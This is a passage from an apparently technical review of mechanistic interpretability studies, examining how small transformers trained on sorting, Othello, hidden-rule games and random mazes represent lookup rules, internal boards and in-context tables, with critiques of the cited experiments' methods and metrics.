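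Their averages could also rise because more agents adopt the mechanism, not because each agent follows it more closely. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that width can change which mechanism a network learns. They trained two-layer transformers to write out a sorted list, using correct answers instead of rewards. With 256 possible numbers, every network of width 32 depended on its second attention layer, and none of width 80 did.

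### The remaining quarter of choices

In nearly a quarter of orders, an accurate agent makes a correct swap other than the one with the largest measured gap. Some of these mismatches may be near-ties, where the agent picks the second-largest gap because the network gives slightly more weight to the gap at that pair. With eight numbers, the agent picks the second-largest gap in 68% of mismatches, compared with 43% for random correct swaps. With six numbers, the figures are 75% and 67%, so near-ties explain less there.

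The number-specific effects N, which the pure rule sets to zero, may also matter. Every sort ends by swapping two consecutive numbers, such as 5 and 4, because an order one swap away from sorted has only that pair out of place. Consecutive numbers should also be the ones an imprecise scale is most likely to put in the wrong order. If the scale puts 4 above 5 in that final state, the pure rule misses the one correct swap. Yet these agents are perfect even though their scales put about two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order on average. Either the errors rarely occur where they would matter, or N corrects them.

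Part of the mismatch could come from how the weights were measured. Bhalla and colleagues define the weights as scores before the softmax, but describe them as lying between 0 and 1, which fits the values after the softmax. The softmax preserves the order of the weights but changes the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, if the numbers 1 to 6 have scores of 0 to 5 and part of the sequence reads 6 5 1, the larger drop is from 5 to 1 before the softmax (4 against 1), but from 6 to 5 after it (0.40 against 0.23). If the network uses the values after the softmax and the experimenters measured the scores, an agent that followed the rule perfectly would sometimes seem to break it.

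### The "local greedy trap"

Some narrow agents failed to sort, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to a "local greedy trap". They say these agents swap the most obviously wrong neighbours and have not learned that fixing a larger disorder sometimes requires temporarily increasing the number of local inversions.

This explanation doesn't work for a task that allows only adjacent swaps. An inversion is any pair of numbers, adjacent or not, in which the larger comes first. Swapping two neighbours changes only their relative order, so swapping a wrongly ordered pair removes exactly one inversion, the most any adjacent swap can remove. Eberl (2026), in *Swap Distance*, gives a machine-checked proof that the minimum number of swaps equals the number of inversions. *Notes on the combinatorial fundamentals of algebra* (2020) uses the same fact to show that any series of swaps of wrongly ordered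 neighbours ends in sorted order. Swapping any such pair is therefore optimal.

If "local inversions" means only wrongly ordered neighbours, a swap can increase their number. The order 2 4 1 3 contains one such pair, and swapping 4 and 1 gives 2 1 4 3, which contains two. But the total number of inversions falls from three to two, and a greedy agent would make this swap.

By the accuracy measure in the same study, an agent that always fixed an obviously wrong pair would score 100%, so the failing agents must sometimes swap neighbours that are already in order. An agent that always takes its most probable action can then get stuck in a loop, where it makes a wrong swap, corrects it, and returns to the order in which it made the mistake. In that case, the problem is the agent's errors about which neighbours are in order, rather than its always taking the most probable action.

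### Correlation and intervention

Bhalla and colleagues report no intervention on the network, so their evidence that agents use the scale in this way is correlational. Agents with a better-ordered scale also chose the largest gap more often (r² = 0.56), but the two measures aren't independent, since a disordered scale also disrupts the gaps. The calculation above is a separate reason to think that the attention weights matter, because without them the network could hardly distinguish one order from another, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network subtracts neighbouring weights. Researchers could test this directly by exchanging the weights of two correctly ordered neighbours, so that the scale drops sharply between them, and checking whether the agent then swaps the two numbers.

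Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied similar networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their 151 transformers had one layer, one head and no MLPs, and output the largest of four numbers. Attention rose steadily with a number's size, and each number received about 3.4 times as much as the number one below it. Zeroing the part of the attention scores that depended on position changed accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. These networks learned from correct answers and copied out the number they attended to, so the result supports the scale but not the subtraction.

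Gatmiry and colleagues forced attention onto numbers of their choice. In networks that needed both attention layers, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the output to the chosen number. In networks that needed only the first layer, the output could be right even when the head attended most to a wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect the MLPs choose among several candidates. The agents trained with PPO have no MLP to make that choice, but the effects of individual numbers in the logit formula could still override the scale.

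### A short rule that isn't a table

The natural table for this task would use five discrete facts, namely whether the left number is larger in each pair of neighbours. These facts give 31 patterns for unsorted sequences of six numbers. A lookup rule would make the same swap for every sequence with the same pattern, whereas the largest-drop rule also depends on the sizes of the drops. For example, 2 1 6 3 4 5 and 6 1 3 2 4 5 have the same pattern, with the first and third pairs in the wrong order. With the weights from the worked example, the largest-drop rule swaps 6 and 3 in the first sequence and 6 and 1 in the second.

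A table could still describe the policy if f(state) were defined as "the pair with the largest drop", but f would then choose the swap and the table would add nothing. The compact description is a set of six values, a subtraction and a choice of the largest result. If this description is right, a policy can be much shorter than its full table of 3,600 entries without being a smaller table over discrete features. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how often agents choose different swaps for orders with the same pattern, which would test this directly.

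Transformers can sort without this mechanism. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a one-layer network that writes out the sorted list one number at a time. At each number, the network attends mainly to the next larger number in the list and copies it. *AlgoPilot* (2025) describes a four-layer transformer that learned to sort by reinforcement learning, with comparisons as its only source of information about the numbers. Its sequences of comparisons and swaps seldom followed any algorithmic pattern.

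## Othello models and the rules found in their neurons

The most developed work on extracting rules from individual neurons uses models of the board game Othello. These models learned to predict legal moves in randomly played games, not to earn reward, so they have no strategy and receive no instruction such as an RTG. They still assign a probability to each possible move, and the same tools apply to them.

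In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the first of these models, OthelloGPT. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 MLP neurons in each. Its input is only a list of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no board or rules. In random play every legal move is equally likely, so a perfect model would give each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecks several well-known probing results, reports that the released model predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

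### The board inside the network

Because discs change colour, a list of moves does not directly show who owns each square. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the board state from the model's activations. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were 76–79% accurate, while nonlinear ones reached up to 98%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that linear probes work much better if they label each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

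Some of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the game. *How High Is 0.6?* includes a baseline that records who placed each disc and when, but never changes a disc's colour. The baseline scored 0.808 and the mine/theirs probes scored 0.986, which is 93% of the possible improvement over the baseline. Linear probes for black and white did not beat the baseline.

The model also uses this internal board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the residual stream to change the owner of individual discs, and the model's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board almost without error. They tried a range of strengths for each edit, so this result is close to a best case.

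OthelloGPT therefore computes the board state from the moves and the legal moves from the board state. These two computations overlap somewhat across its layers, and either could use lookup rules.

### A rule that is right 84% of the time

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) concluded that OthelloGPT probably computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it had also learned one compact algorithm.

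Their working note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule in detail. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This has the form of a lookup rule in which the token is the latest move and f(state) is whether B4 and C4 are both occupied. The rule changes the model's internal representation of the board instead of producing a preference for an action.

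The rule is a guess because it does not depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move. A disc played on A4 must have enclosed something, but it may have done so along the edge or a diagonal.

One neuron in layer 1, L1N421, writes the change. It receives a positive signal from a layer-0 neuron that responds to the move A4. If nobody has played B4, another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, suppresses L1N421. If B4 is occupied, three attention heads in layer 0 carry that information to the current position, where it switches L0N377 off. The note does not explain the corresponding check on C4.

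In a sample of 50 games, L1N421 was inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty and active in the other 44. The rule was right about both squares in 37 of those 44 games (84%). In the other seven, at least one of the two squares belonged to the player about to move. In six of those seven, the model settled on the correct owner only in layer 3 or 4.

This rule accounts for a modest part of the computation. The note attributes to it 20–25% of one change in the internal board, in which C4 went from uncertain to "theirs". The next two neurons contributed another 30% of what the MLP added, and they also push several squares in line with A4 towards "theirs", so the rule is one of several that overlap. Lin and colleagues also found that the rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, although one would expect it to if a general procedure produced it. Their evidence is direct attribution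 and a match across 50 games. Ablating L1N421 would show how much the internal board depends on it.

Empty squares are simpler to track because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The model tracks them with a lookup table that has one entry per square. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, another note from the same project, each playable square has its own layer-0 neuron that responds to a move there, and some layer-0 heads pass this information to later positions.

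### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The second job, finding legal moves, has a known set of correct rules. Each rule specifies an empty square, a direction and the number of opposing discs the move would enclose. For example, A1 is legal if it is empty, B1 is "theirs" and C1 is "mine". Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 such patterns.

They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and scored it with F1. Let precision P be the share of positions with the neuron on that contain one of its patterns, and recall R the share of positions containing one of its patterns in which the neuron is on. Then

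F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A detector has an F1 score of 1 only if it makes no false positives and no false negatives. A neuron that is always on can score well if its patterns occur in nearly every position, so Lin and colleagues counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. They found 610 such neurons with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 positions.

Neurons in layers 4 to 6 recognised 75.2% of the patterns at that standard, and 90.6% with an F1 above 0.9. The total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the four central squares, which are full from the start and can never be played. If the percentages are shares of 1,036, the highest possible score is 92.7%, so 90.6% is close to the maximum.

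Ablation had a much smaller effect than one might expect from these scores. On average, removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% and raised that of each other square by 0.03%. These are presumably percentage points, since 1.5 points shared among about 60 other outputs is 0.025 each. If ten moves are legal, each should have a probability of 10%, so removing one neuron lowers its move's probability by perhaps a seventh.

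In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so a neuron can detect "A1 is legal" almost perfectly and still lower A1's probability. Lin and colleagues suspect that these neurons help to equalize the probabilities of legal moves. A move that is legal along three lines should get no more probability than one that is legal along a single line, but several pattern neurons may promote it at once, so something has to reduce the total.

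### From a neuron to a list of conditions

Lin and colleagues compared neurons with an existing list of patterns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the conditions automatically.

They first recorded each neuron's activation throughout 6,000 games, together with 320 yes-or-no facts about each position. These facts cover whether each square is "mine", "theirs" or empty, whether the latest move was played there, and whether that move flipped the disc on it.

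They then fitted a regression tree to each neuron. A regression tree divides the positions into two groups using one fact, chosen so that activations within each group are as similar as possible, then divides each group again in the same way. Singh and colleagues allowed four divisions in a row, which gives at most 16 final groups. The tree's prediction for a position is the average activation in its group.

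To measure the fit they used

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the neuron's activation, ŷ the tree's prediction and ȳ the average activation. A perfect tree has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

The next step turns the tree into a logical rule. An automatic threshold sorts the final groups into high and low activation. The path to each high-activation group is a list of conditions that must all hold, and the neuron is active if any one of these lists is satisfied. The result is an OR of ANDs, such as "(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (…)". The program also simplifies the conditions, replacing "not theirs and not empty" with "mine".

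Finally, a user can enter a pattern and search for every neuron whose rule it satisfies, including rules that need only part of the pattern. For example, searching for any pattern that begins with an empty C0 will return a neuron whose rule is "C0 is empty".

As a lookup rule, each tree is a table with up to 16 cells. The fitting procedure chooses f, which can use only the 320 facts that the experimenter chose.

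In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. Layers 5 and 6 had the most such neurons. The trees also fitted better than a sparse linear model, which can only add up separate effects and so cannot express a conjunction exactly.

Trees of depth four are too shallow to fully capture many of the patterns in this game. A pattern that encloses three discs has five conditions (one empty square, three "theirs" and one "mine"), but a path in the tree can include only four. By the count used above, 440 of the 1,036 patterns enclose three or more discs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss long conjunctions, so 913 could underestimate how many neurons follow a rule.

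### Replacing and removing rule neurons

To test whether the trees capture what the neurons do, Singh and colleagues took every neuron whose tree had an R² above 0.7 and replaced its activation with the tree's output, one layer after another. They left out layer 7, which simple rules explain poorly. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they replaced the same neurons with their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

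The result is more convincing for layers 5 and 6 than for earlier ones, because the trees read the true board from the game record instead of the model's internal board. The early layers are still computing who owns each disc, so a tree given the true board may add information that the original neuron did not have. Singh and colleagues also fitted trees to the model's internal board and found that they performed about as well, but did not use those trees in this test. The attention heads and all the other neurons continued to work normally, so the test does not show that trees alone could run the model.

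A second experiment tested specific rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then zeroed every neuron that the search had returned for the target. If the rules are right, this should worsen the model's prediction for that square when only the target pattern makes the move legal, and have little effect when only the control pattern does.

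| Effect on the legal square | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Probability below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last two rows give the share of cases in which the probability fell that far. On the strictest measure, the target effect was ten times the control effect for 48 squares (0.077 against 0.0076), but only about four times for all 60. Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 playable squares nearest the centre after finding poorer results there, so the tenfold figure comes from the part of the board where the method works best.

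The neurons clearly matter more for their own patterns than for others. But even on the 48 squares, removing all of them left the legal move with more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms they have not found. The control effect is also far from zero, perhaps partly because the search returns neurons that respond to conditions both patterns share, such as the empty square itself. The neurons therefore fail both parts of the definition of a localised rule, since the model can often do without them and some of them contribute to other behaviour.

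### Sparse features instead of neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. One neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find a short rule for that neuron. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore separated the features before fitting any trees.

Zhang's model plays on a smaller board of 6 by 6 squares and has six layers with a 128-dimensional residual stream. For each layer, Zhang trained a transcoder, a wider network that takes the place of the MLP and in which only a few features are active at once. From the MLP's input x, it computes

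z = W₁x + b₁,
hᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise,
output = W₂h + b₂.

Each of the 8,192 features hᵢ has its own learned threshold θᵢ. Training rewards accurate move predictions and penalises the number of active features. On average, 10 to 30 features were active at a time in the first five layers and 228 in the last. The model still ranked legal moves above illegal ones with at least 99.29% accuracy, compared with 99.62% for its original MLPs.

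Zhang then fitted trees of depth up to 10 to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no descriptors. These include the recent moves, the directions in which discs changed colour and the number of legal moves.

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
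| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

One layer-0 feature is active until somebody plays on either of two particular squares. A layer-1 feature is active near the end of the game, when the board has at least 28 discs and the player has fewer than three legal moves. The decline also appears among the features that the model needed to keep its accuracy. In layer 0, 150 of these 291 features had an F1 above 0.99, compared with two of 800 in layer 5.

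The scores may be somewhat inflated because, for each feature, Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where it was on and off. In layer 0, the average feature is on in about 2.5% of positions. A tree that detects 99% of these and wrongly predicts the feature in 1% of the rest would have an F1 of 0.99 on a balanced sample but 0.83 in ordinary play, where false positives would make up a much larger share of its detections.

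Zhang compared each tree with a random forest of 100 trees to find out why some features are hard to describe. If only the forest succeeds, the descriptors are adequate and the rule is just complicated. If both fail, the descriptors may lack the right concept. Zhang concludes that missing descriptors are the main bottleneck. The figures support this for a second set of features, from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Both methods had an F1 of 0.9 or less for 20.0% of those features, while only the forest exceeded 0.9 for 7.7%. For transcoder features, the shares were 13.1% and 13.3%, so complicated rules are about as common a problem there as missing descriptors.

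Zhang also tested whether the model uses the features. In layer 0, one feature indicates that the latest move was on square 32, and another indicates that it was on square 18. Swapping their activations after a move on 32 reduced the total probability of moves that only 32 makes legal from 12.7% to 0.2%, and raised the probability of a move that only 18 makes legal from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another test, Zhang removed nine layer-4 features related to the owner of one square, and the probability of a move that is illegal on the real board rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The changes are large and specific, but all six of Zhang's tests used the same game.

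### Why the two studies find opposite trends

Singh and colleagues found the most rule neurons late in the network, while Zhang found the clearest rules at the very start. Much of the difference comes from the F1 cutoff. At 0.90, Zhang's last layer does better than the three before it, but many of that layer's trees are deep, and Zhang doubts that people can really understand them.

The two studies also describe positions differently. Zhang's descriptors include the six latest moves, whereas those of Singh and colleagues include only one. This difference matters in early layers, which keep track of moves and their order. For example, a neuron that responds to a move on B3 three turns ago has no short description using Singh and colleagues' descriptors. Those descriptors can still express some early features, such as "nobody has played on square 27", which means the same as "square 27 is empty".

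Another difference is the unit of analysis. Zhang argues that an early neuron that combines several simple facts gives a poor tree, while a transcoder can assign each fact to its own feature. Zhang contrasts F1 scores above 0.99 with R² values of about 0.8 in the earlier work, but the two metrics aren't directly comparable. A tree can identify exactly when a neuron is active, which gives an F1 of 1, and still have a modest R² because it does not predict how strongly the neuron responds.

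Layer numbers are also not directly comparable, because layer 5 is the last of Zhang's six layers but the sixth of OthelloGPT's eight. Both studies find the last layer hard to describe with simple rules. This mismatch in numbering can't explain the whole trend, since fewer than 5% of the features in Zhang's layers 3 and 4 reach 0.99. Applying both methods to the same model, with the same descriptors and cutoffs, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

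### Many local rules or one algorithm

A network can have an accurate internal board and still rely on a bag of heuristics, because it can compute the board with hundreds of local rules. Researchers sometimes treat the two as competing explanations. Zhang cites *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) as evidence that the model relies on local heuristics, but Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that the models do learn the layout of the board.

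Lee and colleagues found that the model's representation of the board is more structured than a list of separate facts. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee and colleagues reconstructed the board with 99% accuracy from one set of vectors for squares and another for states, using 42% fewer parameters. Compressing the original directions to the same size gave 85% accuracy. The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, since about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among them are its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues describe how the model stores the board, but they do not claim that it computes the board in this way.

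A transformer may have little alternative to using local rules. A person following a game updates the board after each move, but a commenter on the 2024 study pointed out that a transformer cannot reuse its finished board this way. At any layer, the position for move 30 can read only what earlier positions had computed by the previous layer. If the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 5, the position for move 30 can first read it in layer 6, when its own board should already be complete. If every update had to wait for the previous finished board, each move would require one more layer than the last. A 60-move game would need about 60 layers, and OthelloGPT has eight.

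The model therefore has to work with partly computed boards. The commenter suggested that, for OthelloGPT, "partly computed" means "probably right", which is a fair description of the A4 rule. The argument rules out move-by-move updating, but the commenter acknowledged that it does not prove heuristics are the only alternative.

A network with many local rules could still be running an algorithm. Another commenter compared the network to a program that checks every square in a loop, which would look like a mass of unrelated local operations if all the checks ran in parallel. A better test is whether a short description generates the whole set of rules. For legal moves it does, because the 1,036 patterns are all the combinations of square, direction and number of enclosed discs that fit on the board. For working out the board, the A4 rule does not carry over to other squares, which is evidence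 against such a description.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) provides the main opposing evidence, describing circuits that copy a disc's colour from earlier moves. Copying is possible within eight layers because it can use colours that are still uncertain, and the same operation can apply to many squares, whereas the A4 rule applies to three. Copying must account for the change of player. Unless it has been flipped, a disc that was "mine" one move ago is now "theirs", while a disc that was "mine" two moves ago is still "mine".

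Singh and colleagues describe these circuits as global and explicitly not rule-based, and say their own trees do not cover them. But Maar's account also contains rules. Each specifies a square, a direction and a number n, and holds when n "mine" discs in that direction have to change colour before the line reaches a "yours" disc on that square. Unlike the A4 rule, these rules share one template for the whole board. General circuits that carry colours forward, combined with many local rules that revise them, fit the evidence better than either alone.

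### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on games from two versions of Othello at once. The version is somewhat like an instruction, because it determines which rules the model should apply. In one variant, only the two outermost enclosed discs change colour. The same opening moves can be legal in both versions but lead to different boards. The input has no label for the version, so the model has to infer it from the moves.

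The model used almost the same internal board for both games. Chawla and colleagues could edit one game's board nearly as well with directions from the other game's probes. They traced the choice between the two sets of rules to a path through the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 5, counting layers from 1. They pushed these components towards one game or the other in positions consistent with both games. Among moves legal in only one of the games, the share of probability on ordinary Othello moves rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they pushed one way and fell to 0.01 when they pushed the other way. Pushing the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

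Ablating the circuit raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115 and lowered the probability on valid moves from 0.999 to 0.964. If both figures describe the same positions, at least two thirds of the lost probability went to moves that are illegal in both games, so the circuit does more than choose between the two games. The model still behaves mostly the same without the circuit.

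The layers that determine which rules the model follows also depend on which games it has learned. In a second variant, enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour, and few openings remain ambiguous for long. For that pair of games, interventions in layers 2 and 3 strongly changed which rules the model followed, while similar interventions in layer 5 had essentially no effect.

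## Agents that must work out the rule or the map during play

A policy's weights don't change during an episode, so a fixed lookup table stored in them works only if it is correct in every episode. MemoryDT had to remember one object to choose which way to turn. Other agents must work out a whole rule or map from what happens during the episode, because it changes between episodes.

A network can work out the rule or map during play in two ways. It can store several tables in its weights and use its context (everything in its input so far) to select one, or it can build a table in the context and use attention to look up the entries. Researchers call it in-context reinforcement learning when an agent improves by using rewards in its context, with no change to its weights.

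### Two hidden rules

*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a game on a 6 by 6 board with a bucket at each corner. The player tries to clear the board by moving pieces of various shapes and colours into the buckets, one at a time. A hidden rule determines which buckets accept which pieces. An accepted piece disappears and earns a reward of 0, while a rejected piece returns to its square and earns a reward of -1. The rules are small tables in which each entry lists some shapes, colours and positions, and the buckets that accept pieces matching them. Some rules also change during play, for example by requiring the player to use the buckets in clockwise order.

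Pulick and colleagues trained a new network for each rule, so each network could learn its rule in its weights over many episodes. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one transformer on two rules. Each episode uses one of the two, and the agent receives no label identifying it.

| Shape | Bucket under R₁ | Bucket under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
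| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

No shape goes to the same bucket under both rules, so any fixed assignment of shapes to buckets fails in some episodes. A good policy needs all eight cells and some way to tell which column applies. One well-chosen move is enough to identify the column. For example, if bucket 1 rejects a circle, the rule is R₁.

The transformer has six layers, eight heads and a width of 256. Its input describes every piece on the board and up to eight earlier rounds, including failed moves. It outputs the coordinates of a piece and then a bucket. Tan and colleagues first trained it to imitate a script's successful moves, then used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a trial-and-error method similar to PPO. After the imitation stage, the model chose a real piece 99.97% of the time, but its bucket matched the script's only 57.6% of the time.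 Guessing between the two rules' buckets for the script's piece would match about 50% of the time, so the model probably learned to use feedback mostly during A2C.

The trained agent often behaves as if R₂ applies and switches to R₁ after a rejection. With nine pieces and two equally likely rules, this strategy averages half a mistake per episode, or 0.056 per piece. Tan and colleagues illustrate the strategy with individual episodes but do not report the agent's actual error rate.

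It is also unclear what makes the agent switch. "Has any move failed?" would suffice as f for most of an episode. But an R₁ episode with one failed move has ten attempts, and by the tenth, the failure has dropped out of the eight-round history. An agent that relied only on the failure would then go back to R₂ and misplace the last piece, while one that also used its accepted moves would not, because these identify the rule too. Measuring errors on the tenth attempt would distinguish the two.

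To switch in response to a failure, an agent also needs a history that includes failures. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained different transformer agents whose input contains the current board and up to six earlier successful moves. A rejected move changes nothing in that input, so it cannot change the probabilities of the agent's next action. The agent may still sample a different action, but it has no record that the earlier guess failed.

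### Features for shapes and buckets

Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's hidden states at the positions where it chooses the coordinates and the bucket. They added a linear head that predicts the agent's action logits from the sparse features. If h is the hidden state, z the features and ℓ the logits, training minimises

‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²,

where D reconstructs the hidden state, G is the added head and β sets the penalty on active features. The last term encourages the autoencoder to keep information that matters for the action.

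To score the features, Tan and colleagues labelled each decision with the shape and bucket the agent chose. For each concept, such as "bucket 2", they grouped every feature whose precision exceeded a threshold. They measured the group's recall, counting a decision as detected if any feature in the group was active. They also averaged recall over thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98, using 10,000 held-out decisions.

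| Concepts | Average recall over thresholds | Recall at threshold 0.8 | Precision of the whole group at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Recall for buckets is perfect, but when any feature in a bucket's group is active, the agent has chosen that bucket only about half the time. A group can be much less precise than its features, even if each is right 80% of the time, because the features may be right about the same decisions and wrong about different ones. At the 0.8 threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is roughly 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets, the reverse of their order on recall. A detector that is always on would have an F1 of 0.40 if all four buckets were equally common.

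The autoencoder also has thousands of features, so a large group of them can easily cover every case. And the bucket is the network's own output, so the hidden state just before the choice has to determine it. Finding the bucket there is weak evidence of how the network chose it.

Some features look more like entries in a lookup table. One is active at the start of episodes when the agent sends circles to bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as expected before any feedback. Another is active when the agent successfully sends squares to bucket 2, which is correct only under R₁. These descriptions are based on the 64 decisions that activated each feature most. The scores in the table cover only shapes and buckets.

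Neither example shows that the network represents the rule separately from the action. No two rules send the same shape to the same bucket, so "square to bucket 2" and "R₁, with a square" describe the same successful moves. A feature for R₁ itself would be active for all four shapes when the agent follows that rule, and Tan and colleagues report no such feature.

They also report no causal test of any feature. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on a much larger network, Llama 3 70B, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. They looked for the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value an agent expected and the reward plus future value it now expects. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with this error. Switching it off made the model significantly worse at a simple two-step game and made its behaviour less like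 that of a standard learning algorithm. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not reduce this resemblance.

A more informative test of the two-rule agent would copy a suspected rule representation from an R₁ episode into an R₂ episode. If the network uses one value to select a stored table, the copy should change the bucket for all four shapes. If it handles each shape separately, copying the features for squares should affect only squares. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used a similar intervention on transformers that predict interacting agents. Given a representation copied from a different history, the transformers predicted what would follow that history almost as well as they normally predict.

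### Selecting a table or assembling one

The two-rule agent probably stores both tables in its weights. In the R₁ episode that Tan and colleagues illustrate, the agent fails with a triangle, then places the triangle correctly, and then sends a star to bucket 1, although its default rule would have sent the star to bucket 3. The agent had received no feedback about stars, so a table built from that episode's feedback would have had no entry for them. A stored table supplies all its entries once the agent has selected it.

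A third rule would give a more direct test. Suppose circles go to bucket 2, stars to 0, squares to 3 and triangles to 1. An agent that can only select R₁ or R₂ would have every move rejected. An agent that assembles a table could learn each shape's bucket from the feedback on its own moves, although it would need at least one accepted move per shape. Success would be good evidence that the agent assembles a table, but an agent that does so could still fail because it handles unfamiliar histories badly. Tan and colleagues did not test the agent on a third rule.

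Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, similarly distinguished, in language models, between recognising a task from training and learning a new association from examples. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* shows what this difference can look like inside a network. Each random process in that study has its own table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one.

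When the training set contained few processes, the second attention layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. It averaged information about pairs of neighbouring symbols into one vector, which identified the process. Copying this vector from a sequence produced by process B into one produced by process A made the network predict with B's table. The table's entries therefore came from the weights, and the context only determined which table the network used.

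With many processes, the second layer instead attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol and used their frequencies as its prediction. Because attention looks up entries supplied by the context, this works for processes that never appeared in training.

The switch came at about 94 processes. Between that number and an estimated 7,000, networks first learned to read the table from the context, then moved to stored tables if training continued long enough. So the same task and architecture can produce either kind of table, depending on how varied the training data is and when training stops.

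### Memories of a new maze

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) prevented the weights from storing the answers. The agent sees each place in a maze as ten numbers, which are drawn at random for every new maze. An entry learned in training, such as "go left from this place", is therefore useless in the next maze.

One task uses a 5 by 5 grid with a reward on an unknown square. The other uses a maze in the form of a binary tree, with seven levels, 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch. From any place, the agent can stay, go back to the parent or go on to the left or right child. Training used incomplete trees, and the tests used the complete one.

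The network is a three-layer transformer with a width of 512. It reads a record of a mostly random walk through the maze, in which each step is one memory token containing a place, an action, the next place and the reward. A query token for the agent's current place comes last, and the network predicts the best action from there. Fang and Rajan trained it with the correct actions as labels, so they used supervised learning to produce an in-context reinforcement learner. In new grids, it came close to its best performance once the context contained a single reward.

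Memory tokens can attend to earlier memory tokens but not to the query, so anything the network computes in them must be ready before it receives the agent's current location, much like the entries of a table.

### The table in the tree maze

In the complete tree, going to a child is the best action in only six places, all on the path from the root to the reward. Going to the parent is best almost everywhere else, so the one-cell rule "go to the parent" is right in about 95% of places. But an agent that follows this rule climbs to the root and stays there.

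Fang and Rajan concluded that the network uses this rule by default and marks the exceptions in its memories. Linear probes could decode from a memory token whether its step lay on the path to the reward and which action would undo that step (the inverse action).

Computing the inverse action can require two memories. Suppose the walk went from P to its left child C and later climbed back. The record of the climb contains "C, parent, P" but does not show whether C is the left or right child. That information is in the earlier record of the descent. If the token for the climb contains "left", the network must have combined the two memories.

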